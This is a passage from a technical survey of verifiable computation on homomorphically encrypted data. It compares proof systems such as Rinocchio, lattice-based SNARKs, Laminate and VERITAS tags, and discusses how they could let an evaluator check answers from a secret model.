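Most of the proving time in the benchmarks above is spent translating polynomial arithmetic into arithmetic modulo one large prime. Since 2014, cryptographers have been designing proofs that work on the polynomials directly. These proofs soon covered additions and multiplications, but ciphertext maintenance has taken much longer. Relinearisation, modulus switching and bootstrapping also split and round numbers, and a proof system that supports only polynomial addition and multiplication cannot express either step.

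### Homomorphic hashing

In 2014, Dario Fiore, Rosario Gennaro and Valerio Pastro proposed shrinking the ciphertexts before proving anything about them. A homomorphic hash maps a long polynomial to a short value so that the hash of a sum or product of two polynomials is the sum or product of their hashes. Evaluating the polynomial at a random point gives such a hash, provided the server cannot choose its answer based on the point.

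The earlier multiplication, (1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X², can be checked modulo 13 at X = 4. The factors are 9 and 7, whose product is 63, or 11 modulo 13. The right-hand side is also 11. If the server returned 3 + 8X + 2X² instead, the value would be 2, and the client would notice. The server then has to prove only the arithmetic on the hashes. As Bois, Cascudo and colleagues explain in *Flexible and Efficient Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (2021), the length of the ciphertexts then adds to the proving work only once per input instead of at every step.

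The 2014 scheme could multiply at most two encrypted values together, and only the holder of a secret key could check the result. In 2020, Fiore, Anca Nitulescu and David Pointcheval removed the need for that key and allowed a few more multiplications. Both schemes hash each polynomial to a single number, so q has to be a very large prime to make a false match unlikely. Bois and colleagues point out that a small computation may need only a 50-bit q, with N = 2,048, while a 250-bit prime requires N = 16,384 and makes every ciphertext 40 times as long. Their hash produces a short polynomial instead of a number and works with any q.

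None of these schemes can prove maintenance operations. In the example, replacing X² with −1 turns the product into 1 + 7X, whose value at 4 is 3, so the hashes no longer match. Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues write in *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs* (2024) that the server in Bois and colleagues' scheme must therefore leave products unreduced and cannot relinearise them. The number of polynomials in a ciphertext and the length of each one then roughly double with every multiplication, so a ciphertext grows to 36 times its original size after three squarings in a row and 528 times after five. Without modulus switching, the noise also soon becomes too large.

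### Rinocchio

Chaya Ganesh, Anca Nitulescu and Eduardo Soria-Vazquez designed Rinocchio, the ring-based system in the 2023 benchmark. Its constraints have the same form as R1CS, one product of two sums, but each value can be a whole polynomial. Viand and colleagues' toy circuit needs only four multiplications of polynomials in Rinocchio, instead of 98,304 multiplications of ordinary numbers.

Rinocchio combines all the constraints into one polynomial equation and tests it at a secret random point. Modulo a prime, this is safe because two different polynomials agree at only a few points. In other rings they may agree at many. For example, 16x = 0 has 16 solutions modulo 256, but only one modulo an odd prime. The random point must therefore come from an exceptional set, in which the difference between any two elements has an inverse. Even numbers have no inverse modulo 256, so an exceptional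 set has at most two elements, such as 0 and 1, and a cheating prover could guess the point half the time.

Real ciphertext moduli allow larger exceptional sets, but for the usual choice of ring the set is no larger than the smallest prime factor of q. With the 45-bit primes of the 2023 benchmark and a circuit of a million constraints, a cheating prover's chance of passing the test can be as high as about 1 in 17 million, far above the 2⁻¹²⁸ that cryptographers usually aim for. Repeating the test with new points lowers this chance but takes more work.

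Rinocchio's more serious limitation is that, like the hashing schemes, it has no native way to prove relinearisation or modulus switching. Atapoor and colleagues consider it impractical for applications with more than a small multiplication depth. It also requires a designated verifier, so the evaluator could not show the proof to a regulator.

Two later projects extend Rinocchio in different ways. *VHENN*, published in June 2025, applies it to neural networks. It packs many values into each ciphertext so that one constraint covers a whole batch of operations, which cuts the number of constraints by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The reported times for setup, proving and checking are more than 10,000 times shorter than those of other privacy-preserving inference schemes. VHENN is meant to hide the model from the client and prove that the server used the authentic one, which is close to what a model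 test needs. However, packing reduces only the proving work that comes from a network's width, and deep networks remain as hard to prove as before.

*Dinocchio* (Sotiraki, Wang and Zhang, 2026) splits the circuit among many machines, each of which proves its own part, and then merges the partial proofs into one. The proof size and checking time stay constant however many machines take part. The test case was multiplying two encrypted 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which takes about 4.3 billion constraints. Sotiraki and colleagues estimate from measurements of the components that proving would take 9.23 hours on 128 machines, 108 times faster than Rinocchio. A single machine would thus need about six weeks. The final proof is 11.4 MB and takes less than 16 seconds to check.

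### A separate proof for each small prime

Atapoor and colleagues found a way to include the maintenance operations. FHE software already stores polynomials in NTT form, as remainders modulo several small primes. In this form, known as double-CRT, every addition and multiplication is arithmetic modulo one small prime, so a separate proof for each prime could cover the computation without emulation.

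Standard SNARKs cannot work directly in the arithmetic of FHE, because they need a modulus of about 256 bits to be secure and the primes in FHE have 30 to 60 bits. Lattice-based SNARKs can, because their security rests on problems similar to the one that protects the ciphertexts and so does not depend on a large modulus. They should also resist attacks by quantum computers.

Maintenance operations complicate the plan because they mix the remainders. For instance, to switch from the modulus q₀q₁q₂ to q₀q₁, the server needs the remainder modulo q₂ to adjust the other two. Atapoor and colleagues therefore divide the computation into layers. Within a layer, each proof involves only one prime, and values cross from one prime to another only between layers.

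The test used a small neural network encrypted with BGV, with N = 4,096 and three 30-bit primes. The network takes between 5 and 100 encrypted inputs, computes three weighted sums and squares them, then combines the squares into one output and squares that. With two layers and three primes, the server has to make six proofs.

| Inputs | Setup | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,821 s | 116 s | 0.60 s |
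| 25 | 2,023 s | 138 s | 0.66 s |
| 50 | 2,129 s | 146 s | 0.73 s |
| 100 | 2,431 s | 167 s | 0.93 s |

The proofs total 187 kB, but generating them requires 11.6 GB of public parameters. Atapoor and colleagues suggest that reusing one general circuit for every layer might reduce the parameters to about a sixth of that size.

In principle the method also covers bootstrapping, though they did not try it. For a network of depth d and width w, the checking time grows in proportion to w·d³, while running the network without encryption takes time proportional to d·w². A client who could run the network without help therefore gains from the arrangement only if the network is very wide compared with its depth.

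That comparison matters less for an evaluator testing a secret model, because the evaluator cannot run the network itself. A bigger obstacle is that the server must send the evaluator every ciphertext that passes between layers, because the proofs refer to them. The evaluator holds the secret key, so it could decrypt these ciphertexts and learn what each hidden layer computed for each question. With enough questions, it could solve for the weights. Atapoor and colleagues suggest adding noise to protect the server's inputs, but this hides only the noise already in the ciphertexts and leaves the intermediate values readable.

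### Native proofs for CKKS

Atapoor and colleagues designed their method for both BGV and CKKS, the natural choice for neural networks, but tested it only with BGV. *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2025), which Cascudo, Costache and colleagues presented at the CRYPTO conference, describes a proof system built specifically for CKKS. The system changes the encryption scheme slightly to make its computations easier to prove.

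The first change enlarges the exceptional set. In the ring with N = 2 and q = 13, X² + 1 factors into (X − 5)(X − 8), which makes the NTT possible but limits the exceptional set to 13 elements. With q = 7, X² + 1 does not factor, so every non-zero polynomial has an inverse and all 49 polynomials form an exceptional set. Cascudo and colleagues compromise by choosing primes for which X^N + 1 splits into factors of degree 4. With 49-bit primes, this gives an exceptional set of about 2¹⁹⁶ elements.

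The NTT then has to stop a little early, which slows the encryption down. With N = 16,384 and six primes, one multiplication took 8.46 milliseconds, compared with 7.20 for ordinary CKKS. This slowdown is small compared with the time any proof takes.

Another change keeps the computation in one ring. Ordinary CKKS drops a prime from q each time it rescales a ciphertext, which shrinks the ring. The modified version keeps all the primes and sets the unused remainders to zero, so one proof system can cover the whole computation.

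To multiply two ciphertexts, the server first multiplies their polynomials, which takes only ring arithmetic and gives three polynomials. The proof for this step uses GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier works backwards from the output, and at each layer it reduces a claim about many values to a claim about the previous layer at one random point.

Relinearisation comes next. The server has to split every coefficient of the triple's third polynomial into its remainders, which ring arithmetic cannot do. But the verifier does not need to check how the server found the remainders, only that they are right. Suppose q = 5 × 7 = 35 and the coefficient is 23. The remainders are 3 and 2, and they recombine as

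21×3 + 15×2 = 93, which is 23 modulo 35.

The server supplies 3 and 2, and proves that they satisfy this equation and are smaller than 5 and 7 respectively. Without the size limits, it could supply 8 instead of 3, because 21×8 + 15×2 = 198 is also 23 modulo 35. The server multiplies these numbers by the relinearisation key, so oversized ones would magnify the key's noise and could ruin the result.

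Finally, the server rescales the product by dividing it by one of the primes and rounding. For example, to divide 23 by 7, it supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. The proof must show that 23 = 7×3 + 2, that the remainder is below 7 and that the quotient is below 5. General-purpose systems handle reductions the same way, but here each equation covers all N coefficients of a polynomial at once.

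Verifying each multiplication therefore requires proving ring equations, which is easy, and range checks, which is harder because ring arithmetic cannot measure a coefficient's size. Cascudo and colleagues handle the range checks by splitting each polynomial into its coefficients and each coefficient into short digits, then proving that every digit appears in a small table of permitted values. The server must commit to each coefficient as though it were a full polynomial, so the data grows by a factor of N. For 1,024 polynomials with N = 8,192, it must commit to at least four lists of more than 8 million elements each.

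The 2025 evaluation measured the main components and estimated that proving one multiplication followed by noise flooding would take 25 seconds on up to 48 processor threads, thousands of times longer than the multiplication itself. A table in the presentation compares the system with earlier ones and has a question mark for efficient bootstrapping. The method covers the kinds of steps used in CKKS bootstrapping, but the team had not shown that it could prove such a long sequence of them. The only system in the table with a tick for bootstrapping computes the proof under encryption, as *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also does.

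### From one multiplication to a small network

The 2025 paper's abstract describes the system as scaling efficiently to larger circuits. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026), however, the same researchers write that the size of the earlier system's proofs effectively limited it to tiny circuits, and they remove the N-fold growth in the range checks.

The improvement relies on the fact that adding multiples of polynomials combines their coefficients in the same way. For example, adding twice 1 + 7X to three times 3 + X gives 11 + 17X, where 11 = 2×1 + 3×3 and 17 = 2×7 + 3×1. A single answer about a combination of polynomials therefore gives the verifier an answer about every coefficient, and the server can commit to the polynomials without unpacking them.

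The new version also proves facts about the circuit's wiring, meaning which output feeds into which input, more efficiently. The wiring is public, but reading all of it would take the verifier as much work as evaluating the circuit. An existing technique would have produced more than 5 GB of proof for this part alone.

Cascudo and colleagues tested the system on three networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. The activation function was x², and each run classified 4,096 samples at once. The largest network required 192 ciphertext multiplications, and the smallest required 48.

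| | Largest network | Smallest network |
|---|---|---|
| Range proofs | 5 min 54 s | 1 min 24 s |
| Proof of the arithmetic (estimate) | 21.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Proof size for the wiring | 171 MB | 167 MB |

These times are for a single thread. The 2025 method ran out of memory on the largest network, which would otherwise have taken it at least 80 minutes on up to 48 threads. The range proofs average less than a tenth of a second per sample across the 4,096 samples, so an evaluator with thousands of test items benefits from sending them together.

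Cascudo and colleagues fully measured only the range proofs. They estimated the rest from its components and have yet to build the full verifier. The parts they timed are quick to check, with the largest range proof they tested taking 1.8 seconds. The networks are also shallow enough to run without bootstrapping, which a language model would need.

### Proving a bootstrapping one step at a time

Researchers have made the most progress on bootstrapping with TFHE, where the operation is relatively light. Even so, translating it directly into constraints is unmanageable. Zama, an FHE company, tried this with reduced parameters and ran out of memory on a 128 GB cloud machine, according to its paper *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*.

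TFHE's bootstrapping is mostly a loop that repeats similar steps 600 to 700 times. Incrementally verifiable computation takes advantage of this by proving one repetition at a time:

1. The server carries out the first step of the loop and proves that it did so correctly.
2. It carries out the second step and makes a new proof with two parts. One part covers the second step, and the other confirms that the proof of the first step passes the check.
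3. It continues in the same way, so that each proof vouches for the step it covers and for the proof before it.
4. The client checks only the last proof, which depends on all the others.

This works because a SNARK is quick to check, so adding the check makes each step only moderately larger. The server needs only enough memory for one step, and Zama reports that an ordinary laptop can run the prover.

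Zama used plonky2, a proof system that is unusually good at proving that its own proofs have been verified. Knabenhans and colleagues had ruled out using the same modulus for encryption and proof when the proof system's prime has 254 bits. Plonky2's prime has only 64 bits, and Zama was able to adapt TFHE to it. Generating a proof that TFHE's bootstrapping ran correctly takes just under 20 minutes on a large cloud machine. The proof is about 200 kB long and takes less than 10 milliseconds to check, as Tremblay Thibault reports in *Proving Correct Execution of TFHEs Bootstrapping using plonky2*. Two general-purpose zkVMs were at least 100 times slower.

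Zama's conclusion that verifiable FHE was "on the verge of practicality" is fair for a single bootstrapping. But TFHE bootstraps one small encrypted number at a time, so if a network needed a thousand bootstrappings, proving them would take one machine two weeks.

HasteBoots (2025) uses a proof system tailored to TFHE bootstrapping instead of a general-purpose one. The time needed to check a proof grows more slowly than the computation. Sotiraki and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether optimisations like these would work for other encryption schemes.

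Zama had also asked whether folding would work better than checking a full proof at every step. Folding merges two claims into one. Suppose the server claims that a = b and that c = d. The verifier picks a random number r, and the server combines the claims into a + r·c = b + r·d. If either claim is false, the combined claim can hold for at most one value of r. The server can fold each step of the loop into a running claim this way and prove only the final claim.

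Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026), in *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, built and timed a folding scheme that works directly with polynomial rings. Its proofs are smaller than those of the best earlier systems, but checking takes much longer, and so does proving, where speed matters most. One difficulty is that the server must also prove that it folded correctly at each step. This involves hash functions, and cryptographers do not yet have one that can be expressed efficiently in ring arithmetic.

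### Encrypted matrix–vector products

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices by vectors. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) builds proofs for this operation only. The client encrypts the vector, and the server multiplies it by a matrix that both sides know. Because the matrix is unencrypted, the server never multiplies two ciphertexts and needs no relinearisation or bootstrapping.

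The proof repairs the flaw in the hashing example, where the values stopped matching once the server replaced X² with −1. The server can account for the replacement by stating how many times it used it:

3 + 7X + 2X² = (1 + 7X) + 2×(X² + 1).

At the point 4, modulo 13, the reduced product 1 + 7X equals 3 and the correction 2×17 equals 8, which add up to 11, as required. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues call this ring switching. Once the server has supplied the correction, the statement concerns ordinary numbers in a field, and fast existing methods can prove it.

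The table gives proving time and proof size for matrices of different shapes. Judging by the reported ciphertext sizes, each block in a row holds 1,024 numbers, so the largest matrix has 256 rows of about a million numbers each.

| Rows | 256 blocks per row | 1,024 blocks per row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 s, 183 kB | 1.56 s, 188 kB |
| 16 | 1.80 s, 204 kB | 4.63 s, 210 kB |
| 64 | 6.69 s, 230 kB | 24.80 s, 234 kB |
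| 256 | 24.96 s, 244 kB | 101.55 s, 250 kB |

The proof hardly grows with the matrix, although the encrypted input grows to as much as 8 MB and the encrypted output to as much as 4 MB. More than half of the proving time goes into the polynomial commitment, so a faster commitment scheme would speed up the whole system.

Once the matrix reaches 256 rows of 128 blocks, or about 34 million numbers, the client spends less time encrypting the vector, checking the server's proof and decrypting the result than it would spend multiplying the unencrypted vector by the matrix. According to Tremblay Thibault and colleagues, no earlier verifiable scheme had achieved this at scale. Verifying a whole network would still require connecting many such products and proving the non-linear steps between them.

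### Which systems can hide the weights

Most of these systems come from research on outsourcing, in which the client knows the function and wants someone else to compute it. An evaluator testing a secret model doesn't know the function, and the systems vary in how well they support this case.

| System | Secret weights |
|---|---|
| Bois and colleagues | Yes in theory, for shallow computations |
| VHENN, using Rinocchio | Yes, as a stated aim |
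| Sotiraki and colleagues | The definition of the proof does not require zero knowledge |
| Atapoor and colleagues | No. The test version omits zero knowledge, and the client receives intermediate ciphertexts |
| Cascudo and colleagues | Not yet. They expect standard techniques to add it |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | No. The matrix is public |

Bois and colleagues describe a version in which the server adds a private input and the client learns nothing about it beyond what the answer reveals. This version requires a zero-knowledge proof system for the small rings their hash produces, and in 2021 they listed building an efficient one as an open problem. Their guarantee is also weak, because an answer counts as correct if some private input would produce it, so an evaluator would have to add a commitment to the weights.

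Bootstrapping involves no weights, but its input ciphertext contains an intermediate value of the model. An evaluator that sees this ciphertext can decrypt it. Proofs of bootstrapping would therefore have to hide their inputs and outputs before an owner could use them inside a secret network.

*Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* ties private inputs to commitments, but only for a single linear layer. Cascudo and colleagues' system can handle several layers, but so far only with weights the evaluator knows. A test of a secret model needs one proof that ties private inputs to commitments and covers several layers.

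## Computing the proof under encryption

In all these systems, the owner computes on the encrypted questions and then proves facts about the ciphertexts. The owner can instead run the SNARK prover homomorphically, which produces an encrypted proof about the plaintext computation. The evaluator decrypts the proof and the answer, then checks the proof against the answer.

### What the proof no longer has to cover

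In the example worked by hand, the proof only has to cover 2×3 + 3×2 = 12, which is two multiplications and an addition. A proof about the ciphertexts would have to cover four multiplications, because each weight multiplies both numbers of a pair, and two reductions modulo 256 at about 13 constraints each. The proof can also omit ciphertext maintenance, because maintenance never changes the message. This removes the 1.5 billion constraints for a TFHE bootstrapping. The owner still has to do the maintenance, but if they do it incorrectly, the answer will be garbled and won't match the proof.

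The difficulty now lies in the prover's own work, which relies on hashing. A typical SNARK prover hashes long lists of intermediate values to commit to them. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, it also replaces a live verifier with a hash function, taking each random challenge from a hash of everything it has sent so far so that it cannot choose the challenge itself. An FHE scheme that adds and multiplies numbers modulo a prime would need an enormous and very deep computation to run a hash function's bit operations on encrypted values.

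### From garbled circuits to blind proofs

According to *HELIOPOLIS* (Aranha, Costache and colleagues, 2024), Gennaro, Gentry and Parno gave the first solution for verifying computation on encrypted data in 2010, by combining FHE with garbled circuits. In a garbled circuit, the client gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and the server can work out only the labels for the actual inputs. The label on the output wire proves the answer, because the server cannot guess the other one. A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, but Gennaro, Gentry and Parno made it reusable by encrypting the input labels, so the server can process them without seeing them. However, the client has to build the garbled circuit, and an evaluator cannot do this without knowing the function.

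HELIOPOLIS applies the same idea to modern proof systems and avoids hashing under encryption by having the owner hash the ciphertexts, which are ordinary data to anyone without the key. A commitment to a ciphertext fixes the message inside it, as long as the key stays the same. But to open one value, the owner has to send a whole ciphertext, and the evaluator has to decrypt it.

The proof-of-concept covers FRI, a test that a committed list of numbers consists of the values of a polynomial with few coefficients. FRI suits FHE because it repeatedly folds the polynomial in half using only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so it never has to multiply two encrypted coefficients together. With the random challenge 2, for example, 1 + 3X + 2X² + 5X³ folds to (1 + 2×3) + (2 + 2×5)X = 7 + 12X.

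FRI needs numbers of about 256 bits to be secure, and an FHE scheme with messages that large would accumulate noise too quickly. Aranha and colleagues therefore spread each number over 16 ciphertexts. They also reorganised the algorithm to reduce its multiplicative depth. For a polynomial with 131,072 coefficients, the standard method has a depth of 35, while theirs has a depth of 1 for folding and 2 to 6 for the preparatory encoding. On a single thread, the owner's part took 43 minutes for a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients, and the check took less than 0.2 seconds.

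Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues, in *Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data*, extended the method to a complete proof system, Fractal. They chose a variant of BFV that can hold 96 numbers of 128 bits in each ciphertext, so the owner does not have to split the numbers. By counting operations and multiplying by the time each one takes, they estimated that proving a computation with about a million constraints (2²⁰) would take 29 hours on one processor core, or 18 minutes on 96 cores. Moving numbers between slots accounts for about 90% of the estimated time.

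Fractal requires all this because the prover commits to every intermediate value of the computation and must encode those values before hashing them. A proof system with fewer commitments would avoid most of the work.

### GKR on a small circuit

GKR, which Cascudo and colleagues used for proofs about ciphertexts, is such a system. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* describes it as avoiding commitments almost entirely. The computation must be a layered circuit, in which each layer uses only the results of the layer below.

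Suppose the question is (2, 3) again and the weights are now (4, 5). The bottom layer contains these inputs, the middle layer contains the products 2×4 = 8 and 3×5 = 15, and the output is their sum, 23. (Real systems calculate modulo a large prime.)

1. The owner sends the line through the two products, p(X) = 8 + 7X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15. The evaluator checks that these add up to the claimed output, 23.
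2. The evaluator picks a random number, say 3. The line gives p(3) = 29, so the owner now has to justify 29 instead of 23.
3. The value p(3) equals −2 times the first product plus 3 times the second. The lines x(Y) = 2 + Y and w(Y) = 4 + Y run through the question and the weights, so both terms are values of g(Y) = (5Y − 2)·x(Y)·w(Y), at 0 and 1. The owner sends g multiplied out, as 5Y³ + 28Y² + 28Y − 16, and the evaluator checks that g(0) + g(1) = −16 + 45 = 29.
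4. The evaluator picks another random number, say 2, at which the owner's polynomial gives 192. The evaluator compares this with the value calculated from the inputs, (5×2 − 2)·x(2)·w(2) = 8×4×6 = 192.

An owner who claims 24 has to send a false line, such as 8 + 8X. Its value at 3 is 32, so the owner then needs a false g whose values add up to 32. As in Artemis, a false polynomial almost never has the right value at a random point if the prime is large. More layers require more rounds of the same kind.

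The owner never committed to the products. It must commit to the weights, however, because the evaluator knows x(2) but not w(2). The weights and the random number 2 are both unencrypted, so the owner can open a polynomial commitment to the weights at 2 without any homomorphic computation.

GKR's prover was originally slow. According to *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced its running time for a circuit of size S to about S·log S, and a parallel implementation then made it another 40 to 100 times faster. These speedups matter even more under encryption, where every step of the prover becomes a much slower homomorphic operation.

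### Laminate

Laminate, the system by Peshawaria and colleagues, runs GKR through blind interaction, in which the owner computes each message under encryption and sends it without knowing what it contains. In the example, the owner would send encryptions of 8 and 7, then of 5, 28, 28 and −16. The owner can use the evaluator's challenges without reading any messages because the challenges are random numbers that do not depend on them.

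With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the owner gets the challenges by hashing the ciphertexts it has already sent. This order is essential because an owner who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 3 could claim the output 28 and send the line 11 + 6X. That line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 28, and its value at 3 is 29, the same as the true line's. The owner could then follow every later step honestly, and the evaluator would accept the wrong answer.

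A blind GKR proof would be very large if each number were sent in its own ciphertext. A circuit with 16 layers of a billion gates takes roughly a thousand rounds, with two or three numbers in each, so at 0.4 MB per ciphertext the proof would be about a gigabyte. Transcript packing puts many of these numbers into the slots of a few ciphertexts. Together with a folding step, it limits the proof to a size that grows with N and with the square of the logarithm of the number of gates.

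The prover can also work on all the slots of a ciphertext at once, as the model does. Laminate adds only a constant multiplicative depth to the model's own, so the extra room for noise that the proof requires does not grow with the size of the circuit. A variant handles circuits made of independent copies of the same computation, one in each slot, as in a test that runs the same model on many questions side by side.

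In October 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues replaced their earlier estimates with measurements from a C++ implementation. The circuits had 2³⁴ gates, about 17 billion, which is roughly the number of additions and multiplications a 7-billion-parameter language model needs to process one token. (Such a model also has non-linear steps, which are harder to compute under encryption.)

| Laminate variant | Integrity overhead | Proof size |
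|---|---|---|
| Smaller proofs | 21–33 | 52–54 MB |
| Less work for the owner | 10–14 | Larger |

If the homomorphic computation takes an hour without a check, the variant with smaller proofs brings the total to between 21 and 33 hours. Groth16's overhead in the 2023 benchmark was a factor of about 45,000, although on a tiny circuit. In both variants, the client spends much less time on each request than it would need to run the computation itself. For a model test, the variant with larger proofs may be the better choice, because sending some extra data is usually less of a burden than doubling the owner's computing time.

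Laminate also has a competitor on smaller circuits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that *Lasagne* produces a 30 MB proof in 6 to 12 minutes on one core, for a circuit with 16 layers and 2²⁰ gates. By their figures, an earlier scheme called Phalanx takes 2.27 hours and produces 61.4 MB, while blind Fractal takes 9.26 hours. Their tests of Lasagne on encrypted face recognition confirmed their time estimates.

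### The soundness bug in transcript packing

On 6 May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues disclosed that earlier versions of Laminate contained a soundness bug in transcript packing, and described a concrete attack that exploits it. A dishonest server could get the client to accept a false result, so in a model test the owner could have sent a wrong answer with a proof that passed.

The repair is a randomised test that the packed data has the required structure. Without it, a server could pack malformed data, and the client had no adequate way to detect this. The test adds λ ciphertexts to the proof, where λ is the security parameter, commonly 128, but does not change the server's estimated running time or the multiplication depth.

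The bug had therefore made the proofs smaller than secure proofs could be. At 0.4 MB per ciphertext, 128 extra ciphertexts come to about 50 MB, so the fix could account for most of the 52–54 MB in the October benchmark.

Laminate first appeared in December 2025. A revision in April 2026 added security proofs, but the bug remained until May. The October revision numerically analyzes the chance of cheating across GKR, the polynomial commitments, transcript packing and the Fiat–Shamir transform together. An evaluator should still ask for an independent review before relying on a system this new, and should record which version produced each proof.

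### Decrypting before checking

In the direct order, the evaluator uses the secret key only after the proof passes, so its decision to reject an altered ciphertext does not depend on the key. In the reverse order, the evaluator has to decrypt the proof to check it, which creates a reaction oracle. The owner can run the model and the prover honestly, alter one ciphertext of the proof as in the reaction attacks described earlier, and learn part of the key from whether the evaluator accepts.

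Fiore notes that the reverse order protects the client's data only if the server cannot learn whether its proofs pass. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues therefore classify the reverse order as secure against passive attackers and the direct order as secure against active ones. Cascudo and colleagues consider the reverse order's weakness inherent to computing the proof under encryption.

As a partial remedy, Gama and colleagues propose never reusing a secret key when the server has a reason to cheat. The earlier rules for marks also apply to proofs, so the evaluator should check all the replies together, announce a single verdict, and not ask for a replacement under the same key when a proof fails.

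Another consequence is that only the evaluator can check the proof. Gama and colleagues solve this with a proof of decryption, in which the evaluator shows in zero knowledge that the opened ciphertexts decrypt to the stated values. Randomly combining about 2,900 ciphertexts into one reduces the evaluator's work to less than 2 seconds, and the proof of decryption is about 12 kB.

To check the public proof, an outsider needs the decrypted inputs and outputs, which in a model test are the questions and answers. The evaluator could show them to a regulator in confidence but could not publish them and keep using the test. If the model's owner sees the public proof, it learns that its own proof passed, so the evaluator still has to retire the key.

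### Keeping the weights out of the proof

The decrypted proof can also expose the model. In the GKR example, the evaluator decrypts the line 8 + 7X and sees that the products are 8 and 15. Dividing them by the question (2, 3) gives the weights, 4 and 5. A commitment does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the proof's messages.

Peshawaria and colleagues designed Laminate for outsourcing, in which the client could run the computation itself but wants to save time. An owner with secret weights would need a zero-knowledge version of GKR. Usually, the owner would commit to random polynomials and then add them to the messages. The October figures do not measure the extra computation this would require under encryption.

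HELIOPOLIS and the blind zkSNARKs can both hide a server's private inputs by starting with a zero-knowledge proof system and masking the noise in the returned ciphertexts. Packing creates another leak, because an evaluator who decrypts a ciphertext to read one number can read all the others in it. In HELIOPOLIS, the owner extracts the numbers needed for each query and repacks them into a smaller ciphertext, which also reduces the computation needed for decryption by a factor of up to 128. Gama and colleagues set the unwanted slots to 0 only in the proof of decryption. This hides their contents from outsiders but not from the evaluator, who has already decrypted the whole ciphertext.

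These guarantees assume that the evaluator follows the protocol. Aranha and colleagues say that protection against a malicious evaluator would require proofs that it encrypted the questions properly, along with either a trusted setup or proofs that it generated the keys properly. They also count a result as false only if no private input would produce it, so an evaluator would have to add a commitment to the weights, as with the definitions discussed earlier.

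### Choosing an order

| | Proof about the ciphertexts | Proof computed under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner proves | Every ciphertext operation, including maintenance | The plaintext computation |
| When the evaluator decrypts | After checking the proof | Before checking the proof |
| Who can check | Anyone, if the SNARK is publicly verifiable | The evaluator, or others with a proof of decryption |
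| Works with CKKS | Yes | No |

The reverse order suits a test that ends with a single verdict better than one with several rounds, because the evaluator needs a new key whenever the owner learns whether a proof passed. The direct order has slower proofs, but it is the natural choice if a regulator or a competitor has to check the proof without seeing the questions.

CKKS may rule out the reverse order for a neural network. Aranha and colleagues explain that these proof systems check exact equations, whereas CKKS decrypts even a fresh ciphertext only approximately. In the earlier example, CKKS turned 3 into 3.125, and a proof containing such a number would fail even though the owner had done nothing wrong. To use the reverse order, an owner therefore has to convert the network to exact whole-number arithmetic for BGV or BFV. This includes replacing the non-linear steps with polynomials and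 keeping every intermediate value small enough for the scheme's message space, without CKKS's built-in rescaling.

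## Cheaper checks with tags, known answers and attested hardware

When a full proof would take too much computation, an evaluator can use a check that takes less. Each such check requires the evaluator to know the function, accept some chance of missing a cheat, or trust a piece of hardware.

### Tags inside the encryption

With a homomorphic tag, unlike an ordinary authentication tag, the owner can compute on both the message and the tag and get a valid tag for the result. The best place for the tag is inside the ciphertext, as part of the message, because ciphertext maintenance leaves the whole message unchanged, including the tag.

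Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics*, present VERITAS, an open-source library that builds such tags for BFV in two ways. Replication encoding works as follows when the question is (2, 3), the function is 3x + 2y and each number gets four slots:

1. The evaluator secretly picks half the slots, say the second and third, and fills them with pseudorandom challenge values. The other slots get copies of the real number. The 2 becomes (2, 5, 1, 2) and the 3 becomes (3, 4, 6, 3).
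2. The owner receives both lists encrypted and computes the function in every slot, which gives (12, 23, 15, 12).
3. The evaluator computes the function on the challenge values: 3×5 + 2×4 = 23 and 3×1 + 2×6 = 15.
4. After decrypting, the evaluator accepts 12 only if the challenge slots contain 23 and 15 and the other slots agree with each other.

To change the answer to 13, the owner has to add 1 to only the first and fourth slots. There are six ways to choose two slots out of four, so a blind guess succeeds one time in six. With the 64 slots that Chatel and colleagues used in their tests, a guess succeeds about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁸ attempts.

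Polynomial encoding takes less space. The evaluator keeps a secret point α and hides each number in a line that equals the number at 0 and a pseudorandom value at α. Suppose α = 3 and the pseudorandom values are 8 and 15. The 2 becomes 2 + 2X, the 3 becomes 3 + 4X, and the evaluator encrypts the coefficients separately. The owner computes 3(2 + 2X) + 2(3 + 4X) = 12 + 14X. At X = 3 this equals 54, which matches 3×8 + 2×15. An owner who changes the 12 to 13 has to adjust the other coefficient to compensate, and cannot do so without knowing α. (The real scheme calculates modulo a large prime.)

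The drawback is that multiplying two encrypted numbers increases the number of ciphertexts. The product of these two lines is 6 + 14X + 8X², which needs three ciphertexts instead of two, and the count keeps growing with depth. The table gives the server's computing time in three of the tests by Chatel and colleagues.

| Task | No check | Replication | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease risk from 32,768 genetic markers | 1.9 s | 22 s | 6 s |
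| Search of 512 encrypted records | 30 s | 1,500 s | 2,500 s |
| Averaging model updates from ten clients | 0.2 s | 13 s | 0.4 s |

The search has a multiplication depth of 7, and polynomial encoding also made the server's reply about 131 times larger. An interactive variant cut the search to 120 seconds, but it requires the client to stay online and process intermediate ciphertexts. In another test, a small neural network classified handwritten digits in 13 seconds, and replication hardly slowed the server because the image left empty slots in the ciphertexts. A language model would have few spare slots and a much greater depth, so the search is probably the better guide to the overhead tags would add. The timings leave out the evaluator's preparatory work on the challenge values, which with 64 slots means running the function 32 times on unencrypted data for each item.

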